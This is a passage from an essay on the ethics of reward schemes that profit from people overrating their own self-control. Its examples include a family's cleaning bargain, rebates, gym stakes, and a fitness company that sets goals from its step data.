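Alice's family did not lie to her, since they would have paid the €10 if she had cleaned her room, but they relied on a false belief she already held about herself. One way to detect this kind of reliance is to ask whether the designer would still make the offer if everyone were going to collect the reward. Alice's family would not, because they would be paying €10 for a car wash they could have had for €3 and a clean room that nobody wanted. A walking programme that budgets for every participant to succeed passes this test, but a shop that sells a $100 product for $110 with a $20 rebate fails it, even if competition leaves the shop no profit.

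Honest disclosure doesn't always put things right, as when Mercer and Taha's warning about low claim rates made people keener to buy.

Consent is a better test if it means agreeing with an accurate idea of how one will behave. Suppose a woman stakes $100 on going to the gym twice a week, knowing that she may well fail, and loses the money. She has no complaint, because the risk of losing was what she wanted from the deal. Alice, by contrast, would have refused the family's offer if she had known that she would stop after the wash. A company that has recorded a customer's steps for months may be able to forecast her behaviour better than she can. It could tell her that people with her record reach this goal one time in ten, which is harder to dismiss than an average for all customers. Her agreement means little if the company keeps the forecast to itself and uses it to choose the goal.

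Some people benefit from a reward they never get, as the violin learner benefited from overrating her dedication. The user with β = 0.2 puts in an effort of 0.06 and makes progress of 1.88 towards the goal of 4.49 before quitting. If each unit of progress improves her health by the equivalent of 0.1, she ends up about 0.13 better off than if she had never been offered the reward.

But her small gain from the unreachable goal, compared with no offer, doesn't justify setting that goal, because an honest scheme would have left her better off. If the company paid the same total reward in daily instalments, she would make progress of 4.47 and gain about 1.25, counting both her health and the money. Her health alone would also benefit more. Her small gain does make the wrong less serious than in Alice's case, where the family took Alice's effort and left her with nothing.

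A designer who sets a hard goal in good faith may have misjudged its difficulty, and people who try and fail have not been wronged. That defence weakens as the company sees the results. If most participants miss the goal in January, and the company knows this but sets the same goal in February and keeps the unclaimed money, it is relying on participants' mistaken belief that they will meet the goal.
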